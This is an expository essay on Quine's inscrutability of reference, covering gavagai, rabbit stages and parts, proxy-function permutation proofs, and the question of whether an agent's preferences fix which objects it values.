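# Gavagai, Proxy Functions and the Question of Which Objects an Agent Values

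## Reference, preference and the translator's problem

The inscrutability of reference is the thesis, in the philosophy of language, that no fact settles which objects a speaker's words refer to. For instance, no fact settles whether "rabbit" applies to rabbits or to something else that is there whenever a rabbit is. The American philosopher and logician Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) put the thesis forward in 1960, and philosophers have argued over it since. The thesis is primarily about words, but people mostly use words to say what they want and value, so it raises a question about preferences too. Suppose we know how an agent ranks all the ways the world might go, and everything the agent does. Is there then a fact about which objects the agent values?

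### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist translating the language of a people whom no outsider has met before. The linguist has no interpreter and cannot rely on related words, as a translator from Frisian into English can. Quine called this task radical translation and admitted that nobody carries it out in so pure a form, since one can nearly always find a chain of people who each know a neighbour's language. In his example, a rabbit runs by, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess.

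To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in one situation after another and note whether the native agrees, disagrees or does neither. Listening alone is not enough. Suppose the language has sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The native volunteers them one at a time, so a linguist who only listens will never learn that the man who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". To interpret the answers, the linguist must know which sounds mean yes and no, and nods and headshakes are a poor guide because they differ between peoples. Quine suggested repeating the native's own remarks back to him. If he usually replies "Evet" and seldom "Yok", then "Evet" is probably yes.

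The linguist also wants to see the native's answer change from no to yes when a rabbit arrives. Agreement while a rabbit is present proves little by itself, because a native may agree all day that someone is away tracking a giraffe, whatever is in front of him.

The evidence, then, consists of what strikes the native's senses and how the native responds, above all which sentences he accepts or rejects and when. Quine was generous about its extent: he counted every response that the native would give under any stimulation, and not just those that some linguist has time to collect. The stimulations that would prompt a yes, together with those that would prompt a no, make up what he called the stimulus meaning of a sentence. (He spoke of stimulations and not of rabbits because a good enough fake would draw the same yes.)

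On this evidence the linguist can translate the whole sentence "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit", with no more risk than any generalisation from samples carries. The difficulty begins when the linguist builds a dictionary, which requires cutting utterances into recurring pieces and matching the pieces with English words and constructions. Quine called these matchings analytical hypotheses, and "*gavagai* means *rabbit*" is one of them. But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a brief stage in its history and a part still attached to it. A speaker whose word applied to either of those would therefore say yes and no at exactly the same moments as one whose word applied to rabbits.

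### Sentences, objects and truth conditions

We need four terms to state the problem exactly, and one sentence can illustrate them all. *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (Reynolds, 1994) uses the example "London is foggy".

The name "London" refers to a city. Reference is the relation between a name and the object it names, and also between a predicate, such as "is foggy", and the objects it is true of. The set of all those objects is the predicate's extension, so the extension of "is foggy" is the set of all foggy things. The extension of a predicate that relates two things, such as "is north of", is a set of ordered pairs. An interpretation of a language assigns an object to each name and an extension to each predicate. Under an interpretation, a sentence made of a name followed by a predicate, such as "London is foggy", is true just when the named object belongs to the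 predicate's extension.

An interpretation must also capture the truth conditions of sentences, not just their truth values. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, points out that speakers agree to "It's raining" on some occasions and not on others, which an account that recorded a single verdict for the sentence would miss. The truth conditions of a sentence are often defined as the possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way for things to be. An interpretation that captures truth conditions in this sense gives each predicate an extension in every world. For example, the extension of "is foggy" includes London in a world where London is foggy, but not in a world where the air there is clear.

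The reference of a sentence's parts determines the truth conditions of the whole sentence. Someone who knows what "London" and "is foggy" pick out in each world can work out in which worlds "London is foggy" is true. It is much less obvious that truth conditions determine reference. Imagine a list that gives, for every sentence of English, exactly the worlds in which that sentence is true. If Quine is right, a reader who knew no English and had only this list could not work out that "London" refers to London.

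### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

The gavagai story is easily read as claiming only that the evidence the linguist has gathered so far leaves the referent open. That is true early in any inquiry. On this reading, the linguist gave up too soon, and more questions might settle the referent.

A much bolder claim is that all possible evidence leaves the referent open. A linguist who knew every answer the native would ever give, under every stimulation, would still be unable to choose between rabbits and their stages. Yet the linguist could simply be ignorant of a fact that no evidence would reveal. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, though perhaps nobody will ever discover what it was.

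The boldest claim, which Quine makes, is that there is no fact about whether the native's word applies to rabbits or to rabbit stages. He holds that the linguist may be mistaken in translating the sentence "Gavagai", but that for a typical analytical hypothesis about words there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". Nimtz stresses that this thesis is not about the limits of knowledge, and that the name "inscrutability" is misleading because it suggests a hidden object that nobody can make out. Quine also came to see the name as misleading, and said that "indeterminacy of reference" would have been better.

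One objection is that a person who grew up with both languages must know which translation is correct. Quine grants that a bilingual may well have a settled way of pairing the sentences of the two languages, and that it may well be encoded in the bilingual's nervous system. But a second bilingual could pair the sentences in a way incompatible with the first and still speak both languages exactly as the first does, so that the two would differ only when asked to translate.

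Nimtz explains that Quine and the philosopher Donald Davidson, who defended a similar view, apply the thesis to every language, including one's own. The thesis is also separate from vagueness and ambiguity. The number of hairs that makes a man bald is unclear because "bald" has no precise boundary, but the choice between rabbits and rabbit stages would remain even if every word had one.

Quine needs a further premise to get from "no evidence could decide" to "there is nothing to decide". As Nimtz states it, the premise is that facts about speakers' linguistic behaviour are the only facts that determine what words mean and refer to. If those facts fit many radically different interpretations equally well, then all of those interpretations are equally correct. Someone who rejects the premise can accept everything Quine says about the linguist's evidence and still believe that "gavagai" refers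 to rabbits because of, say, the word's causal history or something in the speaker's brain. Quine had little patience with meanings that lie behind behaviour and never appear in it. Early in his discussion he considers two men who have all the same dispositions to speak but mean different things. He notes that a critic may call this a distinction without a difference, so he restates his point in terms of rival translation manuals, each of which fits everything that speakers are disposed to say.

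### The arguments of 1960 and 1968

Quine gave two arguments for the thesis, and an objection to one may not affect the other. The argument in *Word and Object* concerns whether a word divides its subject matter into whole rabbits, rabbit stages, or attached rabbit parts. The later argument, in "Ontological Relativity" (1968), uses a proxy function, a one-to-one map that replaces each object with another. A translator who adopts one reinterprets all names and predicates together, so "London" might name Mount Everest, with the predicates reinterpreted to match.

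Quine gradually came to rely on the proxy argument instead. By the revised edition of *Pursuit of Truth* (Quine 1992), a short book meant to sum up and clarify his views, it had become what Reynolds calls his "favorite argument" for the thesis. Nimtz goes further and says that Quine had all but dropped the argument from stages and parts. Nimtz's explanation is that a rabbit has many attached parts, so rabbits can't be mapped one-to-one onto parts, and a translator who shifts from one to the other has to adjust the words for identity and number. Critics had a good deal to say about those adjustments, which a proxy function avoids by leaving such words unchanged.

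Quine's starting point hardly changed in those thirty years. He still began with whole sentences and came to words afterwards. In *Pursuit of Truth*, an observation sentence, such as "It's raining" or "That's a rabbit", is one on which speakers can agree outright when they witness the occasion. Quine thinks one advantage of this approach is that we can study how people learn and use such sentences without first deciding which objects, if any, their words stand for. But his account of the evidence became looser. According to Reynolds, Quine came to think that a translator should match sentences by the perceptual situations in which people accept them, rather than by patterns of stimulation at the senses, since two people's sensory receptors need not be arranged alike.

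### From words to wants

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants by means of a utility function. This is an assignment of numbers to outcomes, or to whole possible worlds, in which a higher number goes to whatever the agent prefers. When an agent cannot be sure what an act will lead to, the theory compares acts by expected utility: multiply the utility of each world by its probability given the act, and add up the results. In symbols, for an act *a* and possible worlds *w*,

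EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*).

Suppose a gardener is fond of rabbits. A world in which a rabbit settles in her garden has utility 10 for her, one with no rabbit but a good crop of lettuce has utility 4, and one with neither has utility 0. If she sows clover, there is a 60 per cent chance that a rabbit settles and a 40 per cent chance that she gets neither, so sowing clover has an expected utility of 6. If she puts up a fence, she is certain to get lettuce but no rabbit, which has utility 4, so she sows clover.

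The particular numbers mean little. If we double each of them and add 5, clover scores 17 and the fence 13, so she does the same as before. There is plainly no fact about whether the rabbit world is "really" worth 10 or 25 to her, and this troubles nobody, because both sets of numbers describe the same preferences.

"She wants rabbits" seems to add something to the agent's ranking of worlds. Her utility function assigns numbers to whole worlds and does not list the objects for whose sake she ranks them as she does. The world with utility 10 contains a rabbit, but it also contains a long series of rabbit stages and many attached rabbit parts. The sentence implies that she wants rabbits, and does not merely get them along with the stages or parts she wants. If no fact settles what "rabbit" refers to, does any fact settle whether an agent wants rabbits?

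The agent's own testimony doesn't settle which objects she values, because it consists of sentences like "I want rabbits", which contain the word whose reference is in dispute. Her thoughts may not settle it either. Nimtz holds that what a person has said is just what she has thought, so indeterminate reference makes thought indeterminate too. In his example, someone asserts that Gene Kelly was the greatest dancer ever. If the thesis that reference is indeterminate is true, that assertion is about Mount Everest and Khrushchev's shoe as much as about Kelly. Nimtz regards this consequence as dire and as a reason to resist the thesis. Anyone who accepts the thesis for beliefs will find it hard to exempt desires, which have objects in the same sense.

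The gardener's actions also fail to show whether she values rabbits or rabbit stages, since she would sow clover and leave a gap in the hedge in either case. The same difficulty arises for a creature that does not speak. Quine concedes that we can learn from an animal's conditioned responses which stimulations it treats as alike, but he denies that this tells us what it counts as the same thing on two occasions. If a fox hunts one rabbit much as it hunts the next, it treats rabbits as alike, but for Quine this does not show that it divides the world into rabbits.

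Still, indeterminacy in what words refer to does not automatically extend to what people want. Quine argued about the reference of terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* describes his contributions to practical philosophy as negligible, so one cannot simply look up his view of preferences. A want might get its object from something other than language, such as whatever would satisfy it. In that case, the gardener's word "rabbit" could be indeterminate even though her desire was definite. To rule this out, a defender of indeterminacy has to show either that what the gardener wants depends on what her words refer to, or that one can reinterpret her wants directly, as Quine reinterpreted words, and still fit her whole ranking and everything she does.

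An opponent might instead reply that the ranking of worlds is the whole of her preference, and that "rabbits" and "rabbit stages" are two ways to describe it, much as a world's place in the ranking can be numbered 10 or 25. This reply works only if both descriptions go with the same ranking. A gardener who wants as many rabbits as possible and one who wants as many rabbit stages as possible may choose differently between two short-lived rabbits and one long-lived rabbit.

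## Rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts

### Pointing and asking about sameness

Quine argued that a linguist cannot settle by pointing whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits, rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts, because nobody can point at one of these without also pointing at the others. A finger aimed at a rabbit's ear is also aimed at the rabbit and at its present stage. The same is true of two other candidates: rabbithood, the feature that all rabbits share, and the single scattered object that consists of all the world's rabbits. If "gavagai" referred to either of these, it would name one thing, as "London" does, so pointing does not even show whether "gavagai" is a name or a general term.

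Pointing would help if the linguist could also ask about identity or number, for example "Is this the same gavagai as that?" Suppose she points to a rabbit's ear at noon and to the same rabbit's foot a minute later, then asks this question. If "gavagai" applies to rabbits, the true answer is yes, because only one rabbit is there. If it applies to stages, the answer is no, because the rabbit's stage at noon is not its stage a minute later. If it applies to parts, the answer is also no, because an ear is not a foot. If the native says yes, the linguist seems to have shown that gavagais are rabbits.

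But she asked the question in the native's language, so she must already have decided which native word (here the invented word "osk") means "is the same as". Nothing she has observed forces this translation. Quine suggests that the expression could just as well mean "is a stage of the same animal as", in which case a man whose "gavagai" applied to stages would also say yes. A similar translation is available for parts. The table shows the expected answer to "Is this gavagai osk that one?" under each pair of translations.

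| "Gavagai" applies to | "Osk" means | One rabbit's ear, then its foot a minute later | One rabbit's ear, then another rabbit's ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbits | is the same as | yes | no |
| rabbit stages | is a stage of the same animal as | yes | no |
| undetached rabbit parts | is a part of the same animal as | yes | no |

The retranslation of "osk" is a compensating change, meaning a second reinterpretation that cancels the effect of the first on whole sentences. Number words need one too. A hutch with one rabbit contains many rabbit parts, yet the native says there is one gavagai. A translator who chooses parts must therefore take the native numeral to count the animals that the parts belong to, so that "two gavagais" becomes "parts of two animals". The plural, the articles, the pronouns and the "is" of "Flopsy is a rabbit" all need similar changes. Quine held that these devices depend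 on one another, so the linguist cannot settle one first and use it to test the rest.

Some logical words are easier to translate than "same". Quine thought that a linguist can recognise the native word for "not" from behaviour alone, because it turns any short sentence that people accept into one they reject, and vice versa. The test for "and" is similar. Both tests use only whole sentences and people's answers to them. There is no such test for "same", because the truth of a sentence containing it depends on which objects its terms apply to, and that is what the linguist is trying to find out.

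In practice any linguist would translate "gavagai" as "rabbit". If she had to match a short native word and a long native phrase with "rabbit" and "rabbit part", she would translate the short word as "rabbit", reasoning that things that stand out as separate wholes are more likely to have short names. Quine accepted this as a rule for translators but denied that it was a law about how people speak. He also thought the rule helped explain why the indeterminacy is so hard to notice. Once the linguist has chosen a translation for "same", she can collect any number of further answers that seem to show that gavagais are rabbits, and she forgets that they show this only because of that choice, which she made freely.

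By this point, Quine had retranslated only one expression and said that the others could "doubtless" be adjusted to match. He offered no pair of complete rival manuals for a real language because, he explained, known languages already have one established way of translating them, and someone would have to redo the whole job from scratch to produce a second. The compensating changes might therefore still fail somewhere in the language, and his critics looked for where they would.

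### White feet, dead rabbits and ears

In *Identity and Predication* (1975), the British philosopher Gareth Evans examined how adjectives combine with nouns. If "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts, what does "white" apply to in "white rabbit"? His test case was a brown rabbit with one white foot, which no English speaker would call a white rabbit.

Suppose first that "white" applies to all and only white things. The brown rabbit's white foot is an undetached rabbit part, so "There is a white rabbit" comes out true. We might instead let "white" apply only to the parts of white rabbits. This excludes the foot, but "white house" then applies to nothing, because no part of a house is part of a white rabbit. Widening "white" to cover the parts of any white thing fixes "white house", but a white foot is itself a white thing, so the brown rabbit counts as a white rabbit again.

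Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, raised a related difficulty in *The Elm and the Expert* (1993). A rabbit's attached ear is an undetached part of a rabbit and, if we count a whole as one of its own parts, also an undetached part of an ear. So if "rabbit" applies to undetached parts of rabbits and "ear" to undetached parts of ears, both words apply to it, and "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true. No English speaker would accept that sentence. Shrinking the extension of "ear" does not seem to help, because any plausible extension will contain some parts of rabbits. The objection does not apply to rabbit stages, since a rabbit stage is the whole rabbit at a moment, and the stage of its ear is only a piece of that.

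Evans argued against rabbit stages using the past-tense sentence "A rabbit was running". On one reading, "was running" applies to a present stage when an earlier stage of the same rabbit ran. But if the rabbit died in mid-stride, it is still true that a rabbit was running, even though the rabbit has no later stage for "was running" to apply to. On another reading, which ignores times, "running" applies to every stage of a rabbit if it applies to any, but then a rabbit that ran yesterday is running now.

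Crispin Wright, in *The indeterminacy of translation* (1997), and Mark Richard, in *Inscrutability* (1997), answered this objection in much the same way. A past-tense sentence can often be read in two ways. "The champion was a beginner" may mean that the present champion used to be a beginner, or that a beginner once held the title. "A rabbit was running" has the same two readings, and Evans's difficulty arises only if we start from a present stage and look back. If the past tense governs the whole sentence, the sentence means that at some past time there was a rabbit stage that was running. That is true of the rabbit that died in mid-stride, whether or not any stages followed.

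Evans tried out some plausible versions of Quine's rival interpretations and showed that they broke down, but he admitted that a better one might exist. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, complains that nobody in this debate had spelled out the rival interpretations in detail, and tries to do so.

### Histories, stages and dots

Williams gives three interpretations of the same fragment of English, which contains names, predicates, "not", "and", "there is", and phrases for what is the case at other times and in other possible worlds. Under one interpretation, "rabbit" applies to a rabbit's whole history from birth to death, taken as a single object spread out in time, which he calls a worm. Under another, it applies to instantaneous rabbit stages. Under the third, it applies to undetached rabbit parts so small that they have no parts of their own, which he calls dots. Wolfgang Schwarz devised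 the original version of the dot interpretation. Quine's undetached parts came in all sizes, and including the larger ones would require combining the treatment of dots with that of histories, which Williams does not do in detail.

The construction presupposes a view of time that Quine also held, on which past and future things exist just as present ones do, and anything that lasts has a temporal part at each moment of its life. Someone who denies that rabbit stages exist can reject the argument at this point. But it isn't enough to say that there are also rabbits of a more ordinary kind, wholly present at each moment, because if the histories and stages exist too, one must still explain why "rabbit" does not apply to them.

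All three interpretations give "A rabbit was running" the same outline:

For some past time *t*, at *t*: there is an *x* such that *x* is a rabbit and *x* is running.

They differ over what *x* can be and what it takes for *x* to be running. If rabbits are histories, a rabbit is a rabbit for as long as it exists but runs only some of the time. Williams therefore follows the philosopher Josh Parsons in distinguishing predicates like "rabbit", whose extensions contain whole histories, from predicates like "running", whose extensions contain stages. The sentence is then true if, at some past time, there was a rabbit history whose stage at that time is in the extension of "running".

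If "rabbit" applies to stages, a sentence like "A rabbit was running" is simpler to interpret. It is true if at some past time there was a stage in the extensions of both "rabbit" and "running". Sentences about the past of something present are more complicated. Suppose we point to a rabbit that is now sitting still and say "That rabbit was running". The present stage never ran, since it did not exist a minute ago. Williams therefore introduces the temporal counterpart relation, which holds between stages of the same lasting thing. "That rabbit was running" is true if the present stage has an earlier counterpart that was running. This reinterpretation of the past tense compensates for the change in what "rabbit" applies to, much as Quine's reinterpretation of "same" did.

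Dots need a further relation, which connects a dot with the other dots that make up the same rabbit at the same moment. Williams calls these its positional counterparts. A single dot does not run in the ordinary sense, so the extension of "running" has to contain a dot when it and its positional counterparts together make up something that runs. "A rabbit was running" is then true if, at some past time and place, there was a rabbit dot that met this condition.

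If "rabbit" applies to stages, Evans's phrase "white rabbit" applies to stages that are in the extensions of both "white" and "rabbit". If "rabbit" applies to histories, a white rabbit is a rabbit history whose present stage is white. Williams points out that, strictly speaking, nothing is then in both extensions, because "white" applies to stages and "rabbit" to histories. "Every white rabbit is a rabbit" is still true because of the rule for combining the two kinds of predicate. So even the history interpretation, which is closest to common sense, needs a rule like this to relate the words to the objects.

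"White" applies to a dot when the dot and its positional counterparts together have a white outer surface, and the context determines which dots are its counterparts. When people are talking about rabbits, the counterparts of a dot in the brown rabbit's white foot are all the other dots in that rabbit. Together they have a mostly brown surface, so "white" does not apply to the dot and nobody has seen a white rabbit. When people are talking about feet, its counterparts are the other dots in the foot, so "white" does apply. Houses work the same way. Evans's three proposals failed because each gave "white" one fixed extension, whatever the noun.

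### Statues, clay and the trouble with ears

Williams argues that letting an extension change with the topic of conversation is not just a trick to save Quine, because stages need this for reasons that have nothing to do with him. Some philosophers, among them Theodore Sider, hold that ordinary things are momentary stages, which last through time by having counterparts at other times. Their difficulty is that different things can share a stage, which Schwarz (2005), in *Semantic Values and Rabbit Pictures*, calls the main problem for a simple stage interpretation.

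Suppose a lump of clay existed for millions of years before a sculptor shaped it into a statue 35 years ago. Many people would say the statue is 35 years old and the clay is millions of years old. But the statue and the clay share the same present stage. If "millions of years old" applies to that stage, then some statue is millions of years old.

Sider's solution is to allow two temporal counterpart relations. When the conversation is about the statue, the present stage has counterparts going back 35 years, and when it is about the clay, they go back millions of years. Williams adds that predicates of age must vary with the counterpart relation. "Exactly 35 years old" applies to a stage when its earlier counterparts, under the relation being used, add up to 35 years. Williams compares this treatment with Wright's earlier suggestion for answering Evans, which was to treat predicates as indexical,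 so that what they pick out depends on the context, as it does with "I" and "now".

The solution raises a problem. "The statue is exactly 35 years old and the clay is millions of years old" should be true, which requires the context to change halfway through. Williams sees no principled way to prevent the same change in "Something is both exactly 35 years old and millions of years old". He advises the defender of stages to concede that this sentence would be true in some peculiar context, and to say that it sounds false because such contexts hardly ever arise. He finds it acceptable if we add that the thing is 35 years old as a statue and millions of years old as a lump of clay. The corresponding odd sentence for dots is "Something is both white all over and mostly black", which could be true of a dot in the white ear of a black rabbit.

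Fodor's sentence, "Something is both a rabbit and an ear", is harder to handle. Williams tries the same treatment on the nouns themselves. On this treatment, "rabbit" applies to a dot when the dot and its positional counterparts make up a rabbit, and "ear" applies when they make up an ear. The dots in an ear then count as rabbits but not ears in talk of rabbits, and as ears but not rabbits in talk of ears. Fodor's sentence can therefore be true only if the context changes partway through. Unfortunately, there is good reason to think the context can change this way. The words "lump of clay" presumably change the context in "Something is both a 35-year-old statue and a million-year-old lump of clay", and "ear" should be able to do the same.

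This result is odd. If someone tugged the white ear of a mostly black rabbit and said, "This is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit", we would hear a pun, with "this" meaning the ear and "it" meaning the animal. If our nouns applied to dots, the remark would simply be true of one object. People readily accept the parallel sentence for stages, "Something is both a statue and a lump of clay", so the objection counts against dots but not against stages.

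### War and Peace, and a hutch on Tuesday

Williams finds further trouble for stages in a sentence from the linguist James McCawley, "John read *War and Peace* yesterday". John did not read *War and Peace* at any single instant yesterday. He was reading some page of it at each instant, but that would have been so even if he had never finished. Finishing it yesterday is not enough either, because he might have had only the last page left. The sentence is true because he read the whole book within a stretch of time that fell inside yesterday.

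In the first version of the stage interpretation, whether a stage belongs to the extension of "read *War and Peace*" doesn't depend on which period we consider. But if John read the book from one in the morning until eleven at night, his stage at noon should satisfy the predicate relative to that whole period and not relative to its first half. Williams concludes that the interpretation must let the extensions of predicates for activities vary from one period to another, while "rabbit" keeps the extension it had. He thinks a follower of Quine can easily accept this, since Quine's claim was about what nouns like "rabbit" apply to.

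A more familiar worry is about counting. Suppose one rabbit spends Tuesday in a hutch. If "rabbit" applies to instantaneous stages, infinitely many rabbits were in the hutch that day. Quine's remedy, proposed in 1960, was to reinterpret "same". The temporal counterpart relation makes this exact, with stages counting as the same rabbit when they are temporal counterparts. All of Tuesday's stages are counterparts of one another, so the count is one. The method also works when one rabbit replaces another. Suppose Flopsy is in the hutch early on Tuesday and then dies, and Mopsy comes into existence later and is in the hutch for the rest of the day. No stage of Flopsy is a counterpart of any stage of Mopsy, so the count is two, which agrees with common sense.

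It is also unclear to Williams whether this reinterprets identity at all, since the relation holds only between things that people would ordinarily say are, were or will be identical. The relation would differ from identity if a rabbit split in two like an amoeba. The stage before the split would be a counterpart of later stages on both sides, but the later stages on one side would not be counterparts of those on the other. Identity does not allow this, because if one thing is identical to each of two things, they are identical to each other. On one way of spelling out "exactly one rabbit", the hutch would have contained exactly one rabbit and also exactly two. Williams rather likes this result because it reflects how confusing it would be to count in such a case. Rabbits do not split, however, so native speakers' answers are unlikely to put this to the test.

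### What Williams concludes

Williams judges that histories and stages yield the same pattern of assent and dissent in all but far-fetched contexts. He says the case for indeterminacy between those two looks strong at first sight. Dots usually do well but give surprising results in quite ordinary conversations, and the sentence about the ear is the worst of these. An opponent of the case for histories and stages must either find new sentences that the interpretations get wrong, or argue that a correct interpretation has to do more than fit what speakers accept and reject. It might also have to be simple, or respect the causes of what people say.

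This falls well short of a proof. Some arguments for indeterminacy, including those that use a proxy function, rest on theorems showing that the rival interpretations agree about every sentence of a language. Williams does not believe there is such a theorem for histories, stages and dots. Schwarz claimed one for his own versions of the stage and dot interpretations, but these have a richer structure, and Williams doubts that the words in them apply to stages and parts rather than to sets of them. Williams offers a clause-by-clause treatment of a fragment of English and answers the known objections. He says a full defence would have to extend the treatment to natural language as a whole.

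That limit matters for the question about preferences because the fragment has no verbs such as "want" and "believe". It does cover what is true at other times and in other possible worlds, which goes well beyond the yes and no answers the linguist gets in front of a rabbit. But it gives rival accounts only of sentences like "There is a rabbit in the garden", and an account of "I want a rabbit in the garden" would take further work.

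The histories, stages and parts are harder to rule out on causal grounds than more exotic candidates. Many philosophers think that a word refers to a thing partly because the thing has the right causal connection with people's use of the word. Anyone who holds such a view will reject a proxy function that makes "London" refer to the star Betelgeuse, which plays no relevant part in causing people to talk about London. This objection is much weaker against rabbit stages and undetached parts. When a rabbit causes someone to say "rabbit", a stage of that rabbit and some of its undetached parts are typically involved in causing it too, since they are where the rabbit is. Williams concludes that adding a causal requirement to a theory of reference does not by itself answer Quine's 1960 argument, and that the theorist still has to go through the details.

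## Proxy functions and why they preserve truth

Unlike the argument from rabbit stages and parts, Quine's proxy argument rests on a theorem with a short proof. Given any interpretation of a language, any proxy function yields a second interpretation under which every sentence keeps its truth value, even if every name refers to something different.

The idea is older than Quine. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege permuted objects to show that one of his axioms did not settle what certain mathematical terms name. *The price of inscrutability* (Williams, 2008) lists modern versions from 1964 onwards by Quine, Davidson, Richard Jeffrey, Hartry Field, John Wallace and Hilary Putnam.

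### A rabbit, a cat and a stone

Write *f* for the proxy function and *f*(*a*) for the proxy of *a*, that is, the object to which *f* sends *a*. The new interpretation follows two rules:

- A name that named *a* now names *f*(*a*).
- A predicate that was true of *a* is now true of *f*(*a*), and a predicate that was true of the pair (*a*, *b*) is now true of the pair (*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)). Predicates are true of nothing else.

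Suppose the world contains only a rabbit called Flop, a cat called Tig and a stone called Rock. Flop and Tig are furry. Rock is heavier than both animals, and Tig is heavier than Flop. Let *f* send Flop to Tig, Tig to Rock and Rock to Flop.

| Word | Old interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Flop" | Flop | Tig |
| "Tig" | Tig | Rock |
| "Rock" | Rock | Flop |
| "rabbit" | Flop | Tig |
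| "furry" | Flop, Tig | Tig, Rock |
| "heavier than" | (Rock, Flop), (Rock, Tig), (Tig, Flop) | (Flop, Tig), (Flop, Rock), (Rock, Tig) |

"Rock is heavier than Flop" is true under the old interpretation because the pair (stone, rabbit) is in the extension of "heavier than". Under the new one, "Rock" names the rabbit and "Flop" names the cat, and the sentence is still true because the pair (rabbit, cat) is in the new extension. False sentences also stay false. "Rock is furry" is false under the new interpretation because "Rock" names the rabbit, and the new extension of "furry" contains only the cat and the stone.

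The stone still has no fur, because only the pairing of words with objects has changed, and the three objects are as they were. "Furry" is now true of a thing when it is the proxy of something furry. Reynolds gives an example with the same pattern, in which *f* sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon and the moon to London. "London" then refers to Everest, so "London is foggy" is true if Everest is the proxy of something foggy. Everest is London's proxy, so the sentence is true exactly when London is foggy.

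A proxy function need not move everything. In Williams's toy example, it swaps a man called Billy with the Taj Mahal and leaves all other objects alone. "Billy is running" stays true because "Billy" now refers to the Taj Mahal, which is now in the extension of "running". We could swap Billy with any other object in the same way, so for any name and any object there is an interpretation on which the name refers to that object and every sentence keeps its truth value.

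### The proof

The proof is by induction on the structure of sentences. We show that the simplest sentences keep their truth values, and then that each way of building longer sentences from shorter ones preserves this. The language has names, predicates, "is the same as", "not", "and" and "there is". We can define other logical words from these. For example, "Every rabbit is furry" means that there is not a rabbit that is not furry.

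The sentence "There is an *x* such that *x* is furry" contains the clause "*x* is furry", which is neither true nor false until *x* stands for something. So we prove a slightly more general claim. Whatever objects a clause's variables stand for, the clause is true under the old interpretation if and only if it is true under the new one when each variable stands for the proxy of its original object.

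*Simple clauses.* In a clause that says one thing is heavier than another, the two terms, which may be names or variables, stand for some objects *a* and *b* under the old interpretation and for *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) under the new one. If (*a*, *b*) was in the old extension of "heavier than", our second rule puts (*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) in the new one. Conversely, if (*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) is in the new extension, the old one contained a pair with those proxies, and that pair must be (*a*, *b*) because *f* is one-to-one. The same reasoning works for predicates with any number of places.

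*Identity.* Since *f* is one-to-one, *a* and *b* are the same object if and only if *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) are. "Is the same as" can therefore keep its ordinary meaning.

The truth value of "not A" depends only on that of A, and the truth value of "A and B" depends only on those of A and B. So if A and B keep their truth values, "not A" and "A and B" do too.

"There is an *x* such that A" is true under the old interpretation exactly when it is true under the new one. Suppose it is true under the old interpretation. Then some object *a* makes A true when *x* stands for it. By what we have already shown for the shorter clause A, the object *f*(*a*) makes A true under the new interpretation, so the whole sentence is true there too. Now suppose the sentence is true under the new interpretation, because some object *b* makes A true. Every object in the new domain is the proxy of something, so *b*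 is *f*(*a*) for some *a*. That *a* makes A true under the old interpretation, so the whole sentence is true there as well.

A complete sentence has no variables left over, so its truth value is the same under both interpretations. This completes the proof.

The object that makes a "there is" sentence true may change. For example, "Something furry is not a rabbit" was true because of Tig the cat and is now true because of Tig's proxy, the stone.

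The proof relied twice on *f* being one-to-one and would fail otherwise. If *f* sent both Flop and Tig to Tig, then "rabbit" would be true of Tig and "Tig" would name Tig, so "Tig is a rabbit" would be true.

### One rabbit, many parts

Moving from rabbits to undetached rabbit parts replaces each rabbit with many objects, so the numerals and the word for sameness had to be reinterpreted too, with no guarantee that these changes would fit together. The proxy function replaces Flop with one object, Tig, so the extension of "rabbit" still has exactly one member, and "exactly one" keeps its original meaning.

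Nimtz notes that a proxy function also preserves the language's grammar and the meanings of its logical words, so the same sentences still follow from one another. Two names that shared a referent still share a referent. The only compensating changes are those that the second rule makes to the predicates, and the theorem guarantees that they work. The drawback is that a proxy, unlike a rabbit part, can be anything.

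### Six interpretations and one symmetry

There are 3! = 6 ways to permute three objects, including the one that leaves everything in place. Each permutation gives an interpretation, and by the theorem every sentence has the same truth value under all six.

| "Flop", "Tig" and "Rock" name | "rabbit" is true of | "furry" is true of | "heavier than" ranks, heaviest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flop, Tig, Rock | Flop | Flop, Tig | Rock, Tig, Flop |
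| Flop, Rock, Tig | Flop | Flop, Rock | Tig, Rock, Flop |
| Tig, Flop, Rock | Tig | Tig, Flop | Rock, Flop, Tig |
| Tig, Rock, Flop | Tig | Tig, Rock | Flop, Rock, Tig |
| Rock, Flop, Tig | Rock | Rock, Flop | Tig, Flop, Rock |
| Rock, Tig, Flop | Rock | Rock, Tig | Flop, Tig, Rock |

No other interpretation over these three objects agrees with these six on every sentence. Sentences such as "Flop is not the same as Tig" require the three names to have different referents, and there are only six ways to assign them. Once the names have referents, sentences such as "Tig is furry" fix the extension of every predicate. With ten named objects, there would be 3,628,800 such interpretations.

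These permutations need not be automorphisms, which are permutations that leave every extension unchanged. If "rabbit" were the only predicate in the language, swapping Tig with Rock would be an automorphism, because "rabbit" would still be true of Flop alone. Once the language includes "furry", the swap is no longer an automorphism, since Tig is furry and Rock is not. "Heavier than" rules out every permutation except the one that moves nothing, because it puts the three objects in a strict order.

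We get a symmetry if we replace Tig with Mop, a second rabbit exactly as heavy and as furry as Flop. Swapping Flop and Mop then leaves the extensions of "rabbit", "furry" and "heavier than" unchanged, so no description that uses only these words could fit one rabbit but not the other. This symmetry depends on what the rabbits are like, and many collections of objects have none.

A proxy function, on the other hand, exists whenever there are at least two objects, however different they are. Quine does not claim that rabbits resemble their proxies, and he reinterprets "fur" along with "rabbit", so the fact that rabbits have fur and Mount Everest has none does not count against him. If his argument needed automorphisms, a single property that rabbits have and their proxies lack would refute it.

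### Other possible worlds

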